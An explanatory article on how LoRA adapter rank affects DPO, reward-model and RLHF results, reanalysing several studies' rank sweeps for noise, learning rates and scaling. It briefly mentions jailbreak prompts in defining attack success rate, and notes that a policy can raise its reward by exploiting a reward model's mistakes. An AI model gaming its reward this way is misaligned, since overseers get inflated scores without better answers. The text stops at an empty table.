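# LoRA adapter rank and the quality of DPO and RLHF training

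## What is adapter rank, and what does a rank sweep measure?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a large language model by freezing its original weights and adjusting only an adapter, a pair of small matrices attached to each selected weight matrix. It takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights, so it is a common choice for training models on human preferences and for safety training. The adapter's capacity depends mainly on its rank. A higher rank makes the adapter larger and gives it more room to change the model. Researchers test how much rank preference training needs by running a rank sweep, a set of training runs that differ in rank and, in a careful sweep, in nothing else that matters.

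### The adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. Take one weight matrix W of the model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA puts in its place

W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so that BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank. The constant α is the experimenter's choice, and α/r, the scaling factor, sets how strongly the adapter's output counts beside that of the frozen weights. (A variant, rank-stabilized LoRA, divides by √r instead.) Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, and the first step begins from exactly the pretrained model. Zeros in both matrices would not work, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor and neither would ever move.

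The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each of them a column of B times a row of A. Each piece adds its column of B to the output, scaled by how far the input points along its row of A. A rank-1 adapter can therefore change a layer's output along only one line, by an amount that depends on one feature of the input. A rank-64 adapter has 64 such pieces, though training may not make use of them all. When Hu and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same GPT-3 model, the leading direction of the two overlapped heavily and the others did not. They suspected that the other directions were mostly noise picked up in training.

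A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, that is 8,192 parameters at rank 1 (0.05% of the matrix), 524,288 at rank 64 (3.1%) and about 2.1 million at rank 256 (12.5%). *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adapters on every weight matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 have about 3 million parameters in total at rank 1 and about 700 million at rank 256.

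### Training on preferences

Preference data consist of prompts with two answers each, and a label for the answer that a person (or another model) preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, uses them in two stages. The first stage trains a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for an answer y to a prompt x. Call that number R(x, y), since r is already the rank. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give for it, the loss is

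−E[ log σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ) ]

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, E the average over the data, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The assumption behind it is the Bradley-Terry model of choice: the larger the gap in reward between two answers, the more likely a person is to prefer the better one. Only the gap matters, so the absolute level of the reward carries no information.

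In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model itself, now called the policy π, to write answers with a high reward. The objective to maximise is

E[ R(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of a frozen reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model was not trained on and scores wrongly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies the penalty at every token for this reason. Both stages can use LoRA. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put adapters in the reward model, the policy and the value model, an auxiliary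 network that predicts reward during training. "The rank" of an RLHF run is therefore ambiguous unless the model is specified. When Sidahmed and colleagues varied the policy's rank, they gave the value model the same rank and used one fixed reward model per dataset.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and show that the policy which maximises it satisfies R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression into the reward model's loss and the prompt term cancels, which leaves a loss in the policy only:

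−E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. A 90% preference for y_w requires the expression inside σ to equal about 2.2. The log-probability gap between the two answers must then exceed the reference model's gap by about 22 when β = 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore requires a larger change in the policy, which may require more adapter capacity.

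### The scores

Most sweeps of DPO and RLHF policies report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 fixed instructions. Its judge outputs a probability of preferring the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a model scores 50% against itself (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Sidahmed and colleagues instead showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won twice and a tie if the decision was split. Win rates computed under these two rules are not directly comparable.

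Judges also favor long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked AlpacaEval's baseline, a version of GPT-4, to be concise, its win rate was 22.9%; when they asked it for as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%. Their correction uses a regression to separate the effect of length from other effects and predict the win rate at equal lengths. On the same test, the corrected rates ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Both raw and corrected rates are still in use, and *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a generalization of DPO, reports them side by side. In a rank sweep, if adapters with higher ranks learn to give longer answers, their raw win rates will overstate their quality.

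Reward models have a simpler measure, pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Some safety scores rise as a model gets safer and others fall, so a reader has to check which kind a paper reports. The harmless rate, as Sidahmed and colleagues use it, is the share of answers that a judge model rates as harmless when asked a yes-or-no question, and higher is better. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts, often jailbreaks written to get round a model's refusals, that draw a harmful answer, and lower is better. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge answers to the 310 forbidden requests in the StrongREJECT test. They define the safety score as the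 proportion of answers judged harmful, yet the safer models have higher scores in their plots. They left out jailbreaks, so their score is weak evidence about attack success.

### Noise and the saturation rank

All of these scores are averages over a limited number of prompts, and a different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p over n independent questions:

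√( p(1 − p)/n )

For a 50% win rate on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the standard error is √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 46.5% to 53.5%. The true error is somewhat smaller because AlpacaEval averages probabilities rather than wins and losses. On the 310 StrongREJECT prompts, the standard error at 50% is 2.8 points.

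Because a sweep compares runs, the relevant error is that of the difference between their scores. If two ranks had answered separate sets of 805 prompts, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.5 points. Since they answer the same prompts, Miller recommends taking the difference prompt by prompt, which removes the noise that comes from some prompts being easy or hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two runs' results, the error falls back to about 1.8 points. Even so, by Miller's sample-size formula, the true gap between two ranks would have to be nearly 5 points for a sweep to detect it four times out of five. Under the same assumptions, if five ranks were equally good, the best would typically score about 3 points above the worst and could be mistaken for the optimum.

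Training also adds noise, because the same recipe with a different random seed yields a different model. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained each of their LoRA configurations three times and reported win rates on 805 prompts with errors of 0.3 points or less. Errors that small can only describe the spread between runs. A careful comparison also needs to include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

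It therefore helps to distinguish the apparent optimal rank, which has the best score in a given sweep, from the saturation rank, the smallest rank above which no further gain can be told from noise. Hu and colleagues' original sweep is old and used supervised training of GPT-3 on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. It still shows the difference well because they report the noise, a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between seeds.

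| Attention matrices with adapters | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| Query, key, value and output | 74.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

With that much seed noise, a gap of less than about 1.4 points between two single runs could easily be chance. In the middle row, the apparent optimal rank is 8, but it beats rank 1 by only 0.4 points, so the saturation rank is 1. In the top row, rank 4 beats rank 1 by 1.7 points, which is a real gain, but it beats rank 2 by only 0.9, which may not be. The saturation rank there is 2 on this evidence, though a few more seeds might well move it to 4. The saturation rank always depends on the precision of the test. A sweep with few prompts and one seed will tend to find a low saturation rank because it cannot detect small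 gains. Hu and colleagues also warned against assuming their result holds for every task, and gave the example of training a model in a language it had not been trained on before.

### What the sweep holds fixed

The table also shows that where adapters are placed can matter more than their rank. Rank 1 on all four kinds of attention matrix scored 74.1, while rank 64 on the query matrices alone scored 70.0 with sixteen times as many parameters. Thinking Machines found the same on much newer models. Adapters of rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than adapters of rank 128 on the feed-forward (MLP) matrices, at nearly equal parameter counts. So a rank sweep of attention-only adapters may level off at a score that adapters placed elsewhere would beat at any rank.

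The result of a rank sweep also depends on how long training runs. In Thinking Machines' supervised runs, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning (training all the weights) for a certain number of steps and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. If a sweep ends before the lowest rank falls behind, every rank looks sufficient.

The results of a rank sweep can also depend on how the experimenter sets α. If α stays at 32 while the rank r goes from 1 to 256, the scaling factor α/r drops from 32 to 0.125, but the factor stays constant if α rises in proportion to r. Some papers describe the first approach as keeping "the same settings", and others the second. Sun and colleagues found that, at a constant rank of 8 on a LLaMA model from 2023, setting α to 1 instead of 64 lowered the win rate by about 6 points, which is more than the difference many sweeps find between their best and worst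 ranks.

The learning rate, the size of each training step, has the largest recorded effect. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the average score of plain LoRA rises from 54.22 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 90.75 at 0.0005. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at only one fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants meant to improve on it, the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. They compared methods, but comparing ranks at one fixed learning rate can mislead in the same way.

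The way learning rates are chosen varies, even within a single paper. For their harmlessness reward models, Sidahmed and colleagues tried five learning rates and reported one best value for the LoRA runs, 0.0002, which is twenty times the best value for full fine-tuning. For helpfulness, they searched over learning rate and dropout and listed the best settings for each configuration. Thinking Machines swept the learning rate separately for every condition, from rank 1 to rank 512, with α at 32. A sweep that changes only r shows how rank affects one training recipe, while measuring what each rank can achieve requires a learning rate suited to that rank.

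## How does the result of DPO change with rank?

Experiments that varied the adapter's rank in DPO training have produced conflicting results. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between ranks 4, 16 and 64 on school mathematics. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to refuse off-task requests and found that results improved steadily as the rank rose. *LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024) reported scores that went up and down as the rank changed, but for a different kind of adapter. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) tried three ranks and chose the middle one. The evidence is strongest for the finding that rank makes almost no difference, and the steady improvement in the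 refusal study may be partly due to its training settings.

| Study | Model | Preference pairs | α | Learning rate | Effect of a higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Solutions to mathematics problems | Not stated | 0.00002 | Almost none |
| Yunis and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Answers and refusals | 16 by default | 0.00001 | Steady improvement |
| Hounie and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Orca pairs (general instructions) | 16 | 0.00005 | Up and down, for LoRTA adapters |
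| Thakkar and colleagues | Four 7B models | Helpful and harmless answers | 16, 32 or 64 | 0.00005 | Rank 16 chosen over 8 and 32 |

All of these models date from before 2025, and none of the four groups describes searching for a new learning rate at each rank.

### Mathematics: almost no effect

Oi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three epochs on preference pairs from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, with β at 1. They measured accuracy as the percentage of test problems for which the model's final answer was right. They also ran their own method, autoregressive DPO (ADPO), at the same ranks.

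| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.53 | 64.37 | 63.84 |
| ADPO | 65.81 | 68.08 | 68.23 |
| ADPO's lead | 2.28 | 3.71 | 4.39 |

The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the three DPO models solved 838, 849 and 842 of them. The gap between the best and worst ranks is eleven problems, or 0.84 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two scores also has a standard error of about 1.3 if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. The gap is well within that error. Rank 16 is the apparent optimum, but on this evidence the saturation rank is 4, the lowest rank in the sweep, and it could be lower.

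The noise between training runs looks smaller. The standard deviation was 0.19 points over three runs of the main DPO recipe, which used rank 16. If it was the same at rank 4, two single runs would rarely differ by more than about 0.5 points by chance. Rank 16 would then have produced a slightly better model for these particular problems, but it might not do better on others.

A spread of 0.19 is low for DPO, however. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models with DPO and also tested them on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation was 0.61 points over three seeds in one experiment and 2.27 over five seeds in another. At 3 billion, two seeds gave 16.45% and 12.43%. Variation of that size would obscure every difference between the DPO scores of Oi and colleagues.

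Li also found a bug that can hide such variation. Li's code did not pass the run's seed to the component that shuffled the training data, which used seed 0 by default. Every run therefore used the data in the same order, and DPO runs with three nominally different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. A small reported spread across seeds is reassuring only if the seeds changed the training runs.

The choice of β may also have helped to make the curve flat. At β = 1, the log-probability gap between the two answers has to shift only a tenth as far as at the common setting of 0.1, and a small adapter may well be enough for that. In the main recipe, accuracy was 62.47% at β = 0.5, 64.37% at 1 and 63.91% at 1.5. That range of 1.9 points is more than twice the range across ranks. No experiment varied β and rank together, so rank might still matter more at a small β.

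ADPO responded more to rank. Standard DPO adds up the log-probability ratios over the whole answer and applies log σ to the total. ADPO cuts each answer into segments (256 in the main version), applies log σ to each segment's total, and adds up the results. Once a DPO-trained policy strongly prefers the right answer as a whole, that pair contributes little to the gradient. Under ADPO, segments where the preference is still weak continue to contribute. Fitting hundreds of segments separately plausibly takes more capacity than fitting one total, though Oi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

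From rank 4 to rank 16, ADPO gained 2.27 points, or 30 problems. That is much more than the noise between its training runs, and about 1.7 times the error from the choice of problems. From rank 16 to rank 64, it gained only two problems. Its lead over DPO grew from 3.71 to 4.39 points in that range, but mostly because DPO's score fell, so the larger lead is not evidence that ADPO needs rank 64. ADPO at rank 4 beat DPO at every rank on the same model and data, which shows that the adapters were not what limited DPO's score.

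### Refusing off-task requests: steady improvement

Yunis and colleagues wanted to restrict a general model to one job, which they called scoping. A scoped shopping assistant, for example, would decline to write code. For a request within the job, the preferred answer in each DPO pair was the correct one and the rejected answer was "I cannot answer that." For other requests, they swapped the two. They tested rank on three jobs in turn: judging the sentiment of a text, summarizing, and working out the result of a described function, which they called program execution.

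The study measured how well the model did its task and how often it refused three kinds of request: those within the task, off-task requests of the kinds used in training, and off-task requests of new kinds (question answering, mathematics problems and general instructions). A good model refuses all off-task requests and none within its task.

For sentiment analysis, both task performance and refusal rates rose with rank under DPO. The trend for summarization was "very slight", and program execution showed a similar pattern. There was probably the most room for improvement on new kinds of request. In a related experiment with several permitted tasks at once, DPO-trained models refused all off-task requests of familiar kinds, but only 54% or 78% of new kinds, depending on the permitted tasks.

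Chance does not explain the whole pattern very well. Each category had 256 test prompts, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and any single step from one rank to the next could easily be noise. A consistent order is less likely to be luck, because if five ranks were equally good, their scores would rise with rank at every step only once in 120 tries. The summarization trend is still weak evidence, since a very slight rise has little practical value even if it is real.

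A more serious possibility is that the higher ranks took larger effective steps. Whether they did depends on α. Yunis and colleagues used Adam, which early in training moves each entry of B by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. At first the r rank-one terms of BA change the output in much the same direction, so their sum grows in proportion to r. If α stayed at 16, the scaling factor α/r cancelled that growth and adapters of all ranks started learning at about the same speed. In that case larger steps do not explain the trend, at least early in training. If α rose in proportion to the rank, α/r stayed constant, so a rank-64 adapter started learning four times as fast as a rank-16 adapter, and a rank-4 adapter a quarter as fast.

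Yunis and colleagues give 16 as their default for both α and rank, but do not say whether they kept α at 16 when they varied the rank. They tuned DPO on a single set of tasks, with sentiment analysis as the permitted job, trying seven learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and five training lengths from 64 to 1,024 steps. The best setting was a learning rate of 0.00001 for 512 steps, which is inside both ranges. At the rank used for tuning, presumably 16, neither a fivefold higher learning rate nor twice as many steps did better. A faster start alone is therefore unlikely to explain further gains above rank 16 on sentiment analysis. Below rank 16, a slower start could have left the adapters undertrained, so results could have improved with rank even if capacity made no difference. The argument about higher ranks is weaker for the other two jobs, because the settings were tuned on sentiment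 analysis.

Supervised fine-tuning gives another reason for caution, because it showed no clear trend with rank on the same jobs with the same model. If learning to distinguish permitted requests from off-task ones needed a high rank, supervised training should have needed it too. The supervised runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the DPO rate. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the losses have gradients of different sizes and shapes, but the difference is consistent with the smaller adapters being undertrained in the DPO runs. A few DPO runs at low rank with a higher learning rate would show whether that happened.

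If the rise does reflect capacity, β could explain part of the disagreement with the mathematics result. Yunis and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 0.75, all below the 1.0 that Oi and colleagues used. Their training therefore required a larger change in the log-probability gap, twenty times as large at the bottom of that range. The kind of change also differed, because Oi and colleagues were improving solutions to one type of problem, while the scoped model had to keep answering some requests normally and give a fixed refusal to almost everything else.

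### LoRTA: up and down, with a different adapter

Hounie and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on a cleaned version of the Orca DPO pairs, with β = 0.1. In the main text, they report that performance varied non-monotonically with rank and that larger ranks brought no improvement. In the appendix, they attribute this to LoRTA, the adapter they proposed, so it should not count as a finding about the rank of ordinary LoRA.

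Ranks in LoRA and LoRTA (low-rank tensor adaptation) are hard to compare. LoRA trains a separate B and A for each adapted weight matrix, while LoRTA trains one set of directions for the whole model and rescales them for each layer, attention head and type of matrix. With adapters on two attention matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, rank-1 LoRA has 524,288 trainable parameters and rank-1 LoRTA has about 4,290. LoRTA would need a rank of about 122 to match rank-1 LoRA's parameter count.

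At rank 1 the two did about equally well:

| Adapter | Parameters | DPO loss on held-out pairs | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 524,000 | 0.44 | 4.08 |
| LoRTA, rank 1 | 4,000 | 0.43 | 4.14 |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, so a difference of 0.06 means little. The loss is more informative. DPO starts from a policy identical to the reference model, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Both adapters therefore learned a good deal about the preferences, and LoRTA did so with less than 1% of LoRA's parameters. Apparently this dataset did not require much capacity under this recipe. Because β was low here too, this is also evidence against β fully explaining the rise that Yunis and colleagues found.

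LoRTA had a lower held-out loss than LoRA at most ranks, but a higher one at rank 2. Too little capacity cannot explain why rank 2 would do worse than rank 1, because a rank-2 adapter can represent any change that a rank-1 adapter can. Unlucky training, unsuitable settings or overfitting could explain it. Hounie and colleagues found that the gap between training and held-out loss was somewhat larger for LoRTA, particularly at rank 2, which suggests overfitting. They had not tuned the hyperparameters and suggested that more tuning might make the results steadier. On MT-Bench, LoRTA scored higher than LoRA at every rank, including rank 2. With differences this small, the rank with the lowest loss need not be the one with the highest MT-Bench score.

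### A grid search that chose rank 16

Thakkar and colleagues compared ranks to choose settings for studying other questions, such as how DPO compares with supervised training and how data quality affects each of them. They tried ranks 8, 16 and 32 for DPO, each with α at 16, 32 and 64, and kept the combination that did best on validation data, which was rank 16 with α at 32. They then trained for 700 steps with batches of 16 pairs, and ran five seeds of each main experiment.

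In their grid, rank 8 with α = 16, rank 16 with α = 32, and rank 32 with α = 64 all have a scaling factor α/r of 2. Since rank 16 did best overall, it also did best among these three. Reporting the three scores would give a small rank sweep with a constant scaling factor.

The choice alone does not show how much better rank 16 performed. If all nine combinations were equally good, one would still score best by chance, and a third of the time it would be one with rank 16. The result supports little more than using rank 16 as a reasonable default for DPO on 7-billion-parameter models.

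Thakkar and colleagues chose rank 64 for supervised fine-tuning and rank 16 for DPO, but this does not establish that preference training needs less capacity, because they tested different ranks for each. The supervised grid covered ranks 32, 64 and 128, while the DPO grid did not include 64. In both cases, they chose the middle value.

### Full fine-tuning as the upper limit

Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the weight change. So if DPO needed more capacity than a moderate-rank adapter provides, full fine-tuning should do better, as long as each method uses a suitable learning rate.

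Oi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 16, but their DPO figures are hard to trust. They report identical DPO scores for both, 64.37% on GSM8K and 18.00% on MATH500, a harder test of 500 problems, while the scores of their three other methods changed. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error. ADPO scored 67.32% on GSM8K with full fine-tuning, slightly below its 68.08% at rank 16, so training all the weights did not improve its score on that test.

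Li compared DPO using LoRA with DPO using full fine-tuning on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. LoRA at rank 16 and α = 32 scored 16.00% on GSM8K, and full fine-tuning averaged 14.44% over two seeds. One full fine-tuning run scored half a point above LoRA and the other scored 3.6 points below it, so the comparison cannot detect a modest difference. The scores also reflected formatting more than mathematics. Before training, the model scored 10.69% when the grader required a fixed answer format and 62.9% when the grader accepted other formats. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.000001, which is low for LoRA.

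Full fine-tuning did outperform LoRA in a study of a much smaller and older model. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They varied the rank only in supervised training, then ran the DPO comparison at rank 8 alone.

| Supervised training, 3 epochs | Accuracy |
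|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 85.67 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 86.34 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 85.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.24 |

These scores come from a development set of 40,430 pairs, which gives each score a standard error below 0.2 points, so the choice of pairs does not explain the drop of 1.19 points from rank 8 to rank 16. The random seed might explain it, because Feng and Yang ran each setting only once. Lack of capacity again cannot be the cause, and they suggest that three epochs gave the larger adapter too few updates to use its parameters. They also kept α at 16 and the learning rate at 0.0002 for every rank, so the scaling factor fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16. Training the rank-8 adapter for longer raised its score to 87.70%, a larger gain than the difference between any two ranks in the sweep.

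DPO then started from the best supervised models. Each preference pair consisted of the correct label and the wrong one, so the preference signal was almost the same as the supervised signal. Accuracy rose from 87.70% to 88.48% with LoRA and from 89.87% to 90.05% with full fine-tuning. DPO therefore reduced the gap left by supervised training from 2.17 points to 1.57.

The gap might have shrunk further with a different learning rate. Feng and Yang tuned their DPO rate, 0.000005, on the fully fine-tuned model and then used it in their later DPO experiments. LoRA can need a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, as it did when Sidahmed and colleagues trained harmlessness reward models. Until someone tunes the rate for the adapter, the remaining gap on GPT-2 is poor evidence that DPO itself needs a rank above 8.

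## How much rank do reward models and RLHF policies need?

Reward models appear to need very little rank. In the largest set of experiments, by Sidahmed and colleagues at Google, reward model accuracy changed little between rank 1 and rank 16 and stayed close to that of full fine-tuning. Rank had mixed effects on the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Compared with rank 1, policies at rank 16 were much better at operating a phone's interface and somewhat more helpful, but slightly less harmless. Rank made no clear difference to how well they summarized messages. These experiments date from 2024 and used models that Google has since replaced. Few researchers have tested a range of ranks with a learned reward model since then.

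### How Google ran the sweep

Sidahmed and colleagues trained adapters of rank 1, 4, 8 and 16 on PaLM 2 S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 language model, and adapters of up to rank 32 on Gemini Pro. They applied the adapters only to the attention matrices.

Before reinforcement learning began, the reward model's adapter was merged into its weights. In the summarization runs, the policy wrote 128 answers per batch and the reward model scored them. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, subject to the usual KL penalty.

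All the policies for a given dataset shared one reward model, so differences between ranks cannot come from the reward model. They could come from the value model, whose rank changed with the policy's. If a rank-1 run did badly, the policy may have had too little capacity, or the value model may have predicted rewards poorly.

PaLM 2 L, a larger version of PaLM 2, judged the finished policies. Sidahmed and colleagues checked this judge against human labels on 50 examples per task, and it agreed with people 77.2% of the time on summaries and 90.7% on harmlessness. If its disagreements on summaries were random errors in a two-way choice, they would shrink a true gap in win rate to 54% of its size (2 × 0.772 − 1), so a 4-point improvement would show up as about 2 points.

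### Reward models: nearly flat

*PERL*, the first version of the study, has the most complete results for reward models. The first four rows of the table give pairwise accuracy. In the last two, the model classified single actions or replies as good or bad.

| Data | Model | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | PaLM 2 S | 77.2 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
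| Harmless answers | PaLM 2 S | 76.0 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
| Helpful answers | PaLM 2 XS | 82.6 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| Neutral answers on disputed topics | PaLM 2 S | 88.5 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Actions in a phone interface | PaLM 2 S | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Replies to coffee orders | PaLM 2 XS | 93.9 | 95.5 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |

Each of the four ranks appears best on at least one dataset, which is roughly what you would expect if rank made no difference. Average accuracy over the six datasets is 84.8% at rank 1, 85.8% at rank 4, 85.5% at rank 8 and 84.6% at rank 16, compared with 85.3% for full fine-tuning.

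The largest gap, 4.1 points between ranks 8 and 16 on harmless answers, is hard to distinguish from chance. The published accuracies in that row all match whole numbers of correct pairs out of 512 (79.1% is 405 pairs), so the test set probably had 512 pairs. The gap would then be 21 pairs, and the best of four equally good ranks would typically beat the worst by about 3 to 4 points by chance.

The neutrality test had at most 437 pairs, so the standard error of the difference between two ranks is more than 2 points, about as large as the whole range in that row. For interface actions, accuracy rose with each increase in rank, but only by 1.4 points in total. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points if the test used all 1,000 examples set aside for it.

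Rank 1 was enough for the helpfulness data, which come from votes on Reddit comments. Their test split is much larger, with 18,409 pairs. If Sidahmed and colleagues used all of it, the fall from 82.6% at rank 1 to 81.3% at rank 16 is about three standard errors, too large to come from the choice of test pairs alone. Extra capacity cannot itself cause a fall, so the likely causes are overfitting, the random seed or the settings.

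Coffee orders are the most likely exception. Rank 1 scored 2.9 points below rank 8, a difference that would be significant with about 400 test examples. The dataset has only about 3,200 labelled replies, most of them presumably used for training, so the test set may have been smaller. About 86% of the replies had a thumbs-up label, so a model that approved everything would score about 86%. The differences between ranks are therefore larger, relative to the possible improvement over that baseline, than they first appear.

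For Reddit summaries, Sidahmed and colleagues concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning from rank 4 upwards. But ranks 8 and 16 scored 1.4 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, about the same as rank 1, so the conclusion depends on one good result at rank 4. They also found that LoRA catches up as models get larger. On this dataset, rank 4 was 2.2 points behind full fine-tuning on the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, and 1 point ahead on the largest, PaLM 2 S. But rank 4 was the best rank on PaLM 2 S, and at rank 8 LoRA was behind on that model too.

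### Do policies improve with rank?

For policies, Sidahmed and colleagues wrote in their text that performance improves with rank, but in the table caption they reported no significant variation in the same results. Whether a change is significant depends on how many prompts the judge evaluated. The last column below gives the number of prompts at which each change would exceed 1.96 standard errors, assuming that the scores are simple proportions and the two ranks' results are independent.

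| Task | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Change | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers (harmless rate) | 98.2% | 96.4% | −1.8 | About 620 |
| Helpful answers (win rate) | 57.9% | 61.3% | +3.4 | About 1,600 |
| Phone interface automation | 77.7% | 86.4% | +8.7 | About 150 |

The improvement in interface automation is very unlikely to be noise from the choice of test cases. An earlier dataset for this task had 800 test episodes, several times the number needed, and the rank-16 policy made 39% fewer errors than the rank-1 policy. So the caption is almost certainly wrong about this task.

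The helpfulness gain of 3.4 points is less certain. It would be highly significant on the full test split of 18,409 prompts, but researchers often use a sample because having a large model judge every answer in both orders is expensive. With 500 prompts, the gain would be only about one standard error.

The harmlessness score fell, which contradicts the text. The share of answers judged harmful rose from 1.8% to 3.6%. The judge disagreed with people on about 9% of the answers in its validation sample, so a slight change in how the policy phrased its refusals could account for a difference this small.

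The caption does fit the summaries of text messages, where win rates ranged from 73.1% to 75.5%. If the judge scored all 500 conversations in the test split, the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 2.8 points, more than the 2.4-point range. Even if the results at different ranks had a correlation of 0.5, the best of four equally good policies would typically beat the worst by nearly 3 points by chance.

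It is not clear why interface automation should need more rank than the other tasks. One plausible reason is that the policy has to read a description of a screen and answer with an action such as a click or a scroll, which is further from its original training than writing a summary. Hu and colleagues had a similar concern about training a model in a new language. Alternatively, the rank-1 policy may have learned too slowly. Sidahmed and colleagues list one policy learning rate for all ranks on each of the two summarization datasets. If they did the same for interface automation, that rate may have suited the higher ranks better. A rank-1 run with a higher learning rate, or a longer run, would help distinguish the two explanations.

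### Higher reward and better answers

In *PERL*, Sidahmed and colleagues measured policies by the highest reward they reached during training. The results for Reddit summaries were:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 2.09 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 2.18 | 2.27 |

They described the increase as monotonic, although rank 4 scored lower than rank 1. The differences are small in practice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap of 0.09 between rank 1 and rank 16 means that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52% of the time. The gap of 0.18 between rank 1 and full fine-tuning raises that to 54%. Both figures assume that the rewards are the reward model's raw scores and that those scores are accurate for these answers.

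The gap was wider on the smallest model. PaLM 2 XXS reached a reward of 0.80 with full fine-tuning and 0.52 at rank 16, a difference that corresponds to a 57% preference for the fully fine-tuned model. If adapters do fall short of full fine-tuning in RLHF, the shortfall seems most likely in small models.

A policy can also raise its reward without writing better answers, by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. For summaries of text-message conversations, *PERL* reports scores from two models that were not used in training. One estimated the probability that a person would find no fault with a summary on any of six criteria, and the other estimated how well the original conversation supported the summary.

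| PaLM 2 XXS policy | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
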